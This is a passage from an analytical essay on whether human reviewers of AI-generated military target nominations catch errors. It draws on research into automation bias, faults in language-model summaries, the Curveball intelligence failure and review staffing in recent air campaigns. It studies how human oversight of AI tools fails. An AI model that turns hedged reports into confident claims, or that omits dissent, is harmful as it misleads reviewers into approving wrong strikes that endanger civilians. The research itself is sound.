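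If the system had already used the report, this calculation would count it twice. Suppose the person has a calibrated score of 0.22, which would have been lower without the report. A reviewer who finds the report in the file learns where part of the score came from, but the chance is still 22 per cent.

However, reading a report that the system has used can lower the chance. The reviewer may discover that the informant was repeating a rumour, or meant a cousin with the same name. If the system gave the report its full tenfold weight and the report is worthless, the odds fall to 27 to 970, a chance of about 2.7 per cent. The reviewer can find this undercutting ground only by opening the source.

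The same reasoning applies when several people review a nomination. According to Opinio Juris, the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say the software's output is only a preliminary step, which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine more carefully in a "target room". That would be a safeguard if these reviewers obtained new evidence or checked the old evidence for faults. If they all looked at the same score, their agreement would not make the nomination more likely to be correct.

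### The case for trusting the score

A serious argument for usually accepting a score is that people who overrule statistical predictions tend to make them worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in every one. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a later review of 136 studies in which the experts did better in no more than 5 per cent.

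A person who has to decide thousands of cases, and whose only relevant information is group frequencies, will make fewer mistakes by following them than by guessing which individuals are exceptions. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that a frequency in a group shows nothing about an individual. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He was right that the individual may differ from the group, but someone who knows only the frequency cannot tell which individuals do.

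Meehl recognised that people sometimes have relevant information that a formula leaves out. For example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, clinicians did worse when they were allowed to overrule a formula, and formulas kept their advantage even when clinicians had extra information, such as impressions from an interview. These findings suggest that more access to the sources will not necessarily improve a reviewer's decisions.

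Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested the argument on judges in a large American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges could overrule it. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from differences between strict and lenient judges. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

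On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent beat it. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges could have done better by overriding at random. Both groups used the algorithm's data in much the same way, and the difference seems to have come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

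### When an override helps

These findings apply only partly to target review. Researchers could compare formulas with experts because they eventually learned the actual outcomes. An armed force may never establish whether a person it killed was a militant, and it has little reason to find out about someone it spared. It therefore has less data for building a good score or showing that one works.

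Mistaken overrides also have different effects. A judge can wrongly release or wrongly detain a defendant, whereas a reviewer who can only accept or reject nominations can prevent a strike but cannot add one. In the worked example, a reviewer who rejected flags at random would spare 97 non-members for every 27 members. On a list that was 90 per cent correct, the same reviewer would spare nine members for every non-member. The argument for following the score is therefore much stronger when the list is accurate, so a reviewer needs to know how accurate it is.

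Still, random rejection is a poor way to protect civilians, and research suggests that reviewers do better when they have information beyond the score. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions, on average, only when the radiologists also received contextual information. Talking Machines includes a summary of a study by Riccardo Fogliato, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child-protection hotline, where a technical fault caused a tool to display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Hotline staff hear what the caller alleges, so they can compare the score with that.

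A reviewer who sees only a score cannot make such a comparison. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, a person whose own judgement is no better than chance should always accept the machine's answer, and the final decisions are then exactly as accurate as the machine. In targeting, this means that a person who approves bare scores does not make them more accurate, however conscientious the person is. The research on statistical prediction may support letting a good score decide, but it does not support counting a reviewer who sees only that score as an additional check.

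Reviewers can check the claim against material that the system did not use, such as a drone image from that morning, which may show that the claim is false. They can also examine the material that the system did use, which may turn out to be old, mistranslated or about somebody else. They need to know which material the system used so that they do not count a report twice. A score should therefore come with a list of the system's sources and their dates, and with access to the sources themselves.

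## What does a summary leave out?

A written summary gives a reviewer more to question than a score does, because it contains specific claims about a person or place. But it can leave out dates and doubts, as the summary of the invented cold store did, hide disagreements, or include claims that no source reported. Researchers have measured these faults in summaries by language models, mostly of scientific and medical text. The best-documented cases in intelligence are summaries that people wrote.

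### Three reports and a summary

In an invented example, an analyst has three reports about a garage on the edge of a town.

- **Report A, intercepted call, 4 March.** A man tells his brother that fighters "may be keeping radios" at the garage.
- **Report B, informant, 9 March.** The informant says that fighters keep radios at the garage. He heard this from the brother in the call. Two of his earlier reports turned out to be false.
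- **Report C, drone video, 20 June.** Men unload boxes from a van at the garage. One analyst thinks the boxes hold radio equipment, and another thinks they hold car parts.

A language model or a hurried person might condense these to: "Three sources show that fighters store radios at the garage. Men have unloaded radio equipment there, and fighters guard the entrance."

| Words in the summary | What the reports contain | Fault |
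|---|---|---|
| "store radios" | The caller said "may be keeping" | Dropped hedge |
| "store", in the present tense | Both reports of radios date from March | Missing date |
| "Three sources" | The informant was repeating the brother, who had heard it from the caller | One report counted as two |
| "sources", with no description | The informant had been wrong twice | Missing reliability |
| "radio equipment" | One analyst thought the boxes held car parts | Missing dissent |
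| "fighters guard the entrance" | No report mentions guards | Unsupported statement |

Each of these changes makes the garage look more like a military site. The shared origin of Reports A and B is particularly easy to miss, because two reports that agree look like confirmation. A similar circular confirmation preceded the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Hedges and dates

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models keep hedges. They asked five models to paraphrase single sentences and had another model judge whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. The judge matched the average opinion of human raters more closely than individual raters usually did. The five models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of sentences from research papers and 24 to 38 per cent of sentences from radiology reports. Most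 raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often.

As Claude Haiku 4.5 kept paraphrasing its own versions of the radiology sentences, the share it had made more certain rose from 20 per cent after one paraphrase to 40 per cent after five. Intelligence may also be rewritten several times, in a translation, an agency report, a target folder and a briefing, before it reaches the person who decides.

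Larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, still altered the certainty of 19 to 27 per cent of the radiology sentences, though newer models may do better. Instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty reduced the share of research sentences changed from 51 to 40 per cent. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removed the overall bias, but a reviewer still cannot tell whether a particular summary overstates or understates certainty.

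A summary can lose a date by changing the tense. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research. They counted a summary as broader than the original if it turned a past result into a present-tense claim, dropped a limit on who the result applied to, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The first change happened to the March reports about the garage.

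Three of the models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a separate comparison on medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in machine summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. However, summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Some broad claims are harmless, because a well-supported result may hold in general. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each one.

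The two studies had different results with a common setting that makes a model choose its most likely wording every time. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad claims with it, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty, mostly increases. An armed force would therefore have to test the setting on its own kind of reports.

### Conflicts, additions and omissions

Models also tend to smooth over disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models contentious questions and documents that contradicted each other. About half the claims in the answers were supported by one document and contradicted by another, but did not acknowledge both sides. Prompts asking for balance barely helped, lowering the share for GPT-5.4 Mini from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent at best.

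Yet a model that compared each claim with each document separately found 90 per cent of the conflicts in a larger test set. So software could probably point out the dispute about the boxes if someone set it to look for disagreements and the file included both analysts' opinions.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) examined 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported statements were the most common fault. A reader with the sources can catch such a statement by checking it against them. Omissions are harder to catch, because every summary leaves out most of its source and the reader has to decide which missing facts matter.

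In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) automated that decision for hospital records. They trained a model to predict which sentences doctors include in their own summaries, then used it to list important sentences that a machine summary had left out. Listing them takes less than 20 seconds per summary. A similar tool for targeting would presumably learn from old target folders. If the people who compiled those folders seldom included contrary evidence, the tool would seldom flag it as missing.

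### Do these results apply to intelligence?

Target intelligence probably resembles a radiology report more than a research paper. Both describe a particular case that is new to the model, such as one patient's chest or one phone call. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite whole radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of the claims in research abstracts. This measure is not yet fully validated for whole documents, but the difference suggests that results from scientific papers overstate how often models would change the certainty of statements in intelligence.

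Even a low rate of change matters in a long file. If a file has 20 such sentences and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of them changes is between 33 and 64 per cent.

A summary may lose more from an intercepted call than from a written report, because speakers hedge informally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising speech from Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, although the effect depended on how the researchers supplied the text. A summary of a call could easily drop the caller's "I suppose" or "someone was saying".

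There seems to be no published test on real target folders, and the closest tests on intelligence text use public material. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) warns that models do worse on longer reports about hackers and can give different answers to the same request. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, sets a standard for verified intelligence that requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources and human review. It found no paper in which a language model fully met that standard.

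Disaster reports are another comparison, because people act on them quickly and need to know who issued them and when. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 reports that models wrote from social-media posts about five disasters with 121 professional reports, mostly from humanitarian organisations. According to one of the four models that judged the reports on Cyclone Idai, the best machine reports covered the expected topics as fully as the professional ones. But in all five disasters, the machine reports were less likely to give details such as the date, the issuing organisation and its authority.

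For the three disasters that Kumar examined most closely, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the official figures for the same day. Most of the missing figures were not in the posts, so a reader who checked the reports against those posts would have found few errors and still not known what was missing. Similarly, if nobody had collected recent images of a target, a reviewer could check its summary against every source in the folder and not know what was missing.

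### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people made most of the same mistakes without software. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the American president, examines the claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The claim came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

Curveball talked to the German intelligence service, which passed its accounts of the conversations to the Defense Intelligence Agency but refused to let Americans question him. Prados (2007) adds in *The Record on Curveball* that the CIA worked from translations of German texts and that the Germans would not give it the original transcripts.

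American intelligence agencies dropped their caveats about Iraq's biological weapons over about two years. In December 2000, they wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm this. In October 2002, their joint National Intelligence Estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, whereas assessments in the late 1990s had said that it could have them.

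The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them, and the other sources had supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of these other sources a fabricator but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". According to the WMD Commission, this apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

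Analysts also had imagery that contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the path he said the mobile trailers used. They set it aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Current American sourcing standards would require analysts to disclose most of this.

Before presenting the material to the UN Security Council in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters reviewing each item. John McLaughlin, then the agency's deputy director, later wrote that removing unreliable material took up much of the time before the speech. Curveball's claims stayed in the speech. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about him by then, but nobody told Powell. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European division, said he warned McLaughlin and the director, George Tenet, but both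 men denied it.

Powell had far more time than most reviewers of targets get, and was looking for weak claims. But he could remove only those he had reason to doubt, and the reasons to doubt Curveball had not reached him.

The WMD Commission found similar faults in the short articles that the president received each morning. The articles had little space to express doubt, and their headlines had none. A series of articles on the same subject also seemed to add confirmation, even when all the reports came from one source.

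### The one-page profiles

Officials who approved American drone strikes under President Obama received an even shorter document. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked military slides from 2011 to 2013 about operations in Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan. Analysts condensed the intelligence on a suspect into a profile known as a "baseball card" and sent it up the chain of command with a target folder. According to one slide, the president took an average of 58 days to approve a target.

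Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, by the law professor Gregory McNeal, describes the card as a single slide with a photograph and details such as the person's rank, family ties, links to attacks, phone number and car. The card also included the specific intelligence behind the nomination and an explanation of its source, which is much more than the invented garage summary contains. The electronic folder behind the card also recorded gaps in the intelligence, but McNeal does not list gaps among the card's contents.

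The reporter Cora Currier told Democracy Now! (2015) that the cards drew heavily on intercepted communications. The Intercept's source, who had worked on such operations, said that analysts often linked phones to the wrong people and might find out months or years later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time". An official who read the number on a card could not have noticed the mistake.

McNeal defends the card on the grounds that it comes at the end of a long process. Analysts and agencies have already checked the intelligence, so the official can assume they have weeded out doubtful targets. The official also hears about dissenting votes and can treat them as a sign of higher risk. A Lawfare reply to The Intercept argues that the slides show a deliberate review of each operation.

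This is a reasonable defence of a short document, and an average of 58 days does not suggest haste. But the card is then only as reliable as the earlier checks, which might all have used the same wrong phone number. The faster strikes discussed later went through less of this process. At Uruzgan in Afghanistan in 2010, some of those involved had chat messages instead of drone video.

### Would links to the sources help?

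Links would let a reviewer see what a summary omits. An official who wanted more than the baseball card could open the electronic folder, and Israeli analysts could reportedly double-click on the Gospel's predictions. But McNeal acknowledges that officials may not ask for more information even though they have the authority to. Armed forces do not publish figures on how often reviewers open such links.

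One reason not to open the sources behind a summary is the work involved. Analysts surveyed for *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of language models on research into hacking, said they typically needed several hours to analyse one incident.

The WMD Commission describes a case in which people who needed source material did not look at it, though it was available. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department passed them to part of the CIA, and the State Department's own analysts warned that they might not be genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and in the meantime they repeated their earlier conclusions to officials who asked about the deal.

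When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. A careful reader could have found the mistake by checking a calendar, but a summary of the deal would probably have left out the date.

Even a reviewer who opens every link will catch some faults more easily than others. In the garage example, the reviewer would see that Reports A and B share an origin and that no report mentions the guards. But the links lead only to what the writer cited. If the writer had ignored Report C, nothing on the screen would lead the reviewer to the analyst who suspected car parts. The links may also stop short of the original material. Links in the 2002 estimate could have led only to translated reports about Curveball, because the Germans had kept the transcripts.

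### Patterns across thousands of records

The best argument for summaries is that some evidence appears only when someone puts many records together. Suppose the same van visited the garage on the night before each of nine rocket attacks, and these visits are scattered among 40,000 vehicle detections. No single image would look suspicious, and a reviewer who opened a dozen at random would learn nothing. A summary of the nine visits would give the reviewer a reason to suspect the garage. A summary could also give a reason to reject the target, for example by showing that the van delivered bread to the whole street every night.

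*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists finding patterns in large amounts of data as one possible use of language models in intelligence. The suggestion came from a chatbot, Copilot, so it is weak evidence that the models do this well. But a reviewer who looked only at individual sources would miss any pattern that software did find.

To judge the pattern, the reviewer would need to know how many vehicles and places the software had searched, since a large search can produce matches by chance, like the 15 described earlier. The reviewer would also need to know how many independent sources the records came from. About 100 reports describing mobile weapons plants also formed a pattern, but they all came from one man, Curveball.

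## How much checking fits into the time reviewers have?

A large armed force could have checked every target carefully at the average pace of the American strikes on Iran in 2026, but a team of 20 could not. Spending two hours on each target would have taken about 57 analysts working 12-hour shifts. In experiments, people under time pressure tend to rely more on a machine's advice, including when it is wrong. Software could free time for checking, but there is little evidence that armed forces have used the saved time that way.

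### What a check involves

Published time estimates cover whole reviews, not the separate steps. The table below uses assumed times to divide two hours among the steps of checking the invented cold store.

| Step | Time | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open the folder and note the date and origin of each item | 10 minutes | The only picture of army trucks is from 2021 |
| Find the latest imagery | 20 minutes | The vans and market stalls |
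| Read the reports and go through the phone call with a linguist | 30 minutes | The informant is untested, and "the parts" could mean anything |
| Search for contrary evidence | 40 minutes | The town has a second cold store |
| Consult another analyst | 20 minutes | Someone new to the file reads it differently |

A reviewer can tell when a report is finished but not when a search for contrary evidence is complete, so that search is probably the easiest step to cut short. Reviewers can also spend much longer waiting for information than checking it. If nobody has a recent picture of the town, someone must request one, and the satellite may not pass over until the next day, however many analysts are available.

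One of the few published estimates comes from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Kern (2023), in *Organic Software Development*, describes how its analysts used to return to each target about every two years and review all the available intelligence by hand. Updating a target's folder took as long as two weeks. In late 2021 the command introduced software that alerts analysts to new reports about a target, and over the first six months an update took 45 minutes on average. The analyst has to decide whether there has been a change in the target's function, importance to its wider system, vulnerability, critical elements or collateral damage concerns.

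A full review could take up to two weeks, while analysts whom the software has directed to new material take 45 minutes on average. Comparing these figures therefore overstates how much the checking time for the same work fell.

One officer estimated that reviewing a target in Gaza took 20 seconds, while the Washington Post's estimate was three minutes to five hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day at these speeds would require the following staff.

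| Time per target | Analyst-hours a day | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 45 minutes | 750 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 417 |

The actual number of reviewers needed would be higher, because people need days off and an imagery analyst cannot stand in for a linguist. Reviewers also have to check the nominations they reject. If they reject one in four, approving 1,000 targets requires 1,333 checks. At two hours each, those checks would take about 222 people instead of 167.

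### The pace in Iran

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the think tank RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American campaign, which began on 28 February. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare reports. That is an average of about 460 targets a day over the first 12 days and 340 a day over the 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

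The number of strikes can exceed the number of targets, since several strikes can hit one target. An Israeli official told the Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

Spending two hours checking each of 900 targets within those first 12 hours would have required 150 analysts working at once. At the 12-day average, it would have required about 76, and at the 38-day average about 57. Even twice as many analysts would be a modest staff for a war of that size, so the number of targets did not by itself rule out careful checks. Analysts with the right skills may still have been scarce. A person familiar with American targeting told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts at Central Command. The United States sent more analysts to vet targets during the campaign.

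Adding people is harder at the point of approval. A former defense official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves targets. One commander who had to approve 900 targets in 12 hours would have 48 seconds for each. Commanders can avoid this by approving planned targets in advance and delegating other decisions. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level or even junior commanders will have to make most decisions. Each would have more time per target, but some might have less access to the intelligence.

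### Targets planned for years and targets found in minutes

According to Tollast and colleagues, the opening pace of 900 strikes in 12 hours was possible only because the attackers had brought together decades of data. Analysts can check planned targets before a war starts, so the checks need not fit into the same 12 hours. If each check took 45 minutes, 14 analysts working 12-hour shifts could do 900 checks in about four days.

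However, early checks go out of date. Kern writes that a target folder stays mostly unchanged until someone nominates the target for a strike, or perhaps looks at it years later. Strategic Command reviews its targets periodically, but the Joint Staff does not require this. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets in Iran may not have been checked again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the campaign began.

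The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If these are person-hours, 5,000 of them would be about 34 minutes for each of the 8,900 targets the two forces had hit by 11 March. The phrase is too vague for a firmer estimate, but it amounts to less work per target than it sounds like.

A missile launcher that software has just found on drone video may fire or drive away within minutes, so a two-hour check would usually mean letting it go. In the public demonstration of Maven, the recommended unit could engage the detected vehicle in under four and a half minutes. A second analyst could watch the video in that time but would have little time to search for contrary reports. The video is fresh, though, and the reviewer can see whether the vehicle looks like a launcher and whether people are standing near it.

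Other kinds of detection are harder to confirm quickly. Tollast and colleagues point out that direction-finding, which locates a radio or radar from its signal, becomes less accurate at long range, and that an enemy can transmit false signals. Except in remote, unpopulated areas, staff will therefore need a second sensor to confirm the target, and that sensor may be in use elsewhere.

A fixed building rarely needs such a quick decision. The cold store will still be there tomorrow, and a day's delay makes little difference to the attacker unless someone is about to move the drone engines. If the reviewer has only a few minutes, that is because of how many targets the command wants to strike that day and how many people it has assigned to check them.

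### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The comparison between about 20 people using Maven and a team of 2,000 in 2003 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the 18th Airborne Corps. The larger team handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, and Probasco writes that many people consider that team the most efficient in American military history.

The exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. They can show how fast a small team finds a target and passes it to a unit that can fire, but they are a weaker test of whether the team would notice that a building was no longer military. Michael Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency.

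Twenty people on 12-hour shifts can do 240 hours of work a day. With 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes for each, including the time to match it to a weapon and assess the damage afterwards. That is enough to open the cold store's folder and perhaps glance at the latest image. A staff of 2,000 on the same shifts would have 24 working hours per target.

Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a single cell of 20 people made them all, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

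### What time pressure does to reliance

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment close to target review. People looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved the overall result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

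Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could even correct people's tendency to ignore a very good aid. This agrees with research on statistical prediction, in which people often overruled a good formula for poor reasons. But a reviewer in a hurry may have no way of knowing whether the aid is that good, especially if the software has just moved to new terrain.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how often people follow bad advice. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to lists of symptoms. On average, the AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with countdown timers on the screen.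 The best medicine scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's advice shown first** | | |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
| Inferior or wrong advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| Average score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| **No AI** | | |
| Seconds per puzzle | 86 | 44 |
| Average score | 0.66 | 0.51 |

People in a hurry did much better with the AI than without it, even though they followed more of its bad advice. Their average score hardly fell, so a targeting staff that tracked only overall accuracy might not notice its reviewers accepting more of the machine's mistakes. Another group had to answer before seeing the advice, and the share of bad advice they followed rose less with the timer, from 36 to 44 per cent.

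In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without a timer, and the timer did not significantly increase how often they followed bad advice. One likely reason is that people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed. If reviewers of targets behave the same way, a quieter week alone will not make them careful again.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found a smaller effect. It measured how strongly the advice influenced 28 participants, and the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Participants with more professional experience relied on the advice less. The measure combines the influence of good and bad advice, so the rise does not show that participants' decisions got worse.

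Haste increased reliance in all of these experiments except the first Swaroop one, but we can't tell from these results how large the effect would be in a targeting staff. Trained analysts might resist bad advice better than online volunteers. But the puzzles came with all the necessary information on the screen and an explanation that people could easily verify, which reviewers of targets often lack.

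### Does automation free time for checking?

Supporters of automation argue that software can do the tedious work and leave people more time to think. AFCENT, the US Air Force's command in the Middle East, describes a script that checks the formatting of products about targets in minutes, a job that could previously take a day per product. The script's developer, Balster, said that analysts could "better focus on the essential content".

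Whether reviewers spend longer checking each target depends on what the command does with the time that software saves. Suppose 100 analysts each work 12 hours a day and together handle 300 targets a day, and each target takes three hours to prepare and one hour to check. Software then cuts the preparation to half an hour per target.

| What the command does | Targets a day | Analysts | Checking time per target |
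|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 300 | 100 | 1 hour |
| Spends the saved time on checking | 300 | 100 | 3.5 hours |
| Cuts staff | 300 | 38 | 1 hour |
| Adds targets | 800 | 100 | 1 hour |
| Adds even more targets | 1,600 | 100 | 15 minutes |

The argument holds only if the command limits both staff cuts and the growth in targets, and if the people who gain time have the skills and source access to check. Even if checking time stays constant, the number of mistakes can increase as the number of targets grows. If 2 per cent of approved targets are wrong, 300 targets include 6 mistakes and 800 include 16.

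The best evidence that an armed force has used saved time for checking comes from Strategic Command. Kern reports that after it introduced the alerts, it reviewed every target once a year instead of every two years, and analysts learned of new intelligence as agencies published it. Kern helped to lead the project, so this is not an independent assessment. The extra checking probably used only a small part of the time saved, since two 45-minute updates over two years take an hour and a half, while a single update used to take up to two weeks. The software can only alert analysts to changes that someone has reported.

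Elsewhere, commands seem to have used the time saved mainly to work faster and with smaller staffs. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in Iran, praised AI tools for turning work that took hours or days "into seconds". Tollast and colleagues report that one European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking each target for two hours would take 500 people working 12-hour shifts. The team behind Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons, has adopted the principle that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

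Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards slow a process down because they add steps. Checks that people carry out do take time, but an automatic warning that the newest image is three years old need not add a noticeable delay. Many of the practitioners they spoke to doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, because enemies who ignore the rules would be faster. That is a reason to hurry when a launcher is about to fire, but a much weaker one when the target is a warehouse.

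Civilian users of AI do not automatically spend the time it saves them on checking either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said that relying on the AI let them turn their attention to other things. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some chose to check less, and others checked less without noticing at the time.

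An armed force could test the claim by recording what its reviewers look at before and after new software arrives. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used a laboratory version of this method. Participants had 5 or 10 seconds to inspect an X-ray image and uncovered it with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much each person had seen before deciding. For target review, a log could record which reports and images each person opened and for how long. It would show whether reviewers had spent any of the saved time on the sources, though it would not prove that they had thought about them.

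## Does access to the sources help people catch a machine's errors?

Access to the sources helps people catch a machine's errors, but not reliably. Some people never open the evidence, while others view all of it, including data that contradict the machine, and still accept its answer. The most detailed experiments come from simulated control rooms, where researchers can record every reading a person opens. Fewer experiments have tested military tasks, and those have mostly used students, cadets and members of the public.

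### Looking without seeing

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin has studied the question with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When part of the system fails, a program offers a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve, and the participant decides whether to order that repair. The screen hides the tank levels, gas flows and graphs that the participant needs to check the diagnosis. Clicking on one shows it for 10 seconds, and a log records each click. The display works much like a target label with links to its sources.

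In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand, then gave 42 of them a program that diagnosed faults. They explicitly warned these students to check each diagnosis. The program was right 18 times in a row before it gave a false diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Of the 14 students who worked without the program, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not hard to find.

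Only seven of the 18 had skipped any of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the program was right, so they may have been opening the readings out of habit without taking them in.

To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the false diagnosis, when it was much too low. The fifth knew the data contradicted the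 program but could not clearly explain the decision. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble remembering.

An earlier experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found more people who had simply not checked.

| Experiment | Participants given a false diagnosis | Accepted it | Of these, had opened all the necessary readings |
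|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | About a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 12.5% | 5 of 11 |

The last column gives the share of mistaken people who had looked at everything, not the chance that someone who looks at everything will be mistaken. That chance could be quite low if most of the people who caught the error had also opened all the readings. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, participants who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who missed it. In the first of the 2012 experiments, the two groups had opened about the same amount.

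A log of opened files is therefore good evidence of which files a reviewer did not look at, but weaker evidence that they correctly saw what was in the files they did open. Someone who expects a weapons depot could open the November 2025 image of the invented cold store, glance at the vans and remember them as army trucks.

The program was still useful. In the three blocks where it was available, students who had it diagnosed about 98 per cent of the faults correctly, including the fault the program got wrong, compared with about 91 per cent for students without it. But the mistakes made by students with the program were concentrated in that one case, and a target review is meant to catch such cases.

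### When do people open the evidence?

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied both how often a machine was right and whether people could check it. Their 256 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers as faulty. They had to decide whether to send each flagged container for reworking while also doing sums to order supplies. The alarm was correct 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers produced these differences by changing the base rate, the share of containers that were faulty, and used the same detector throughout.

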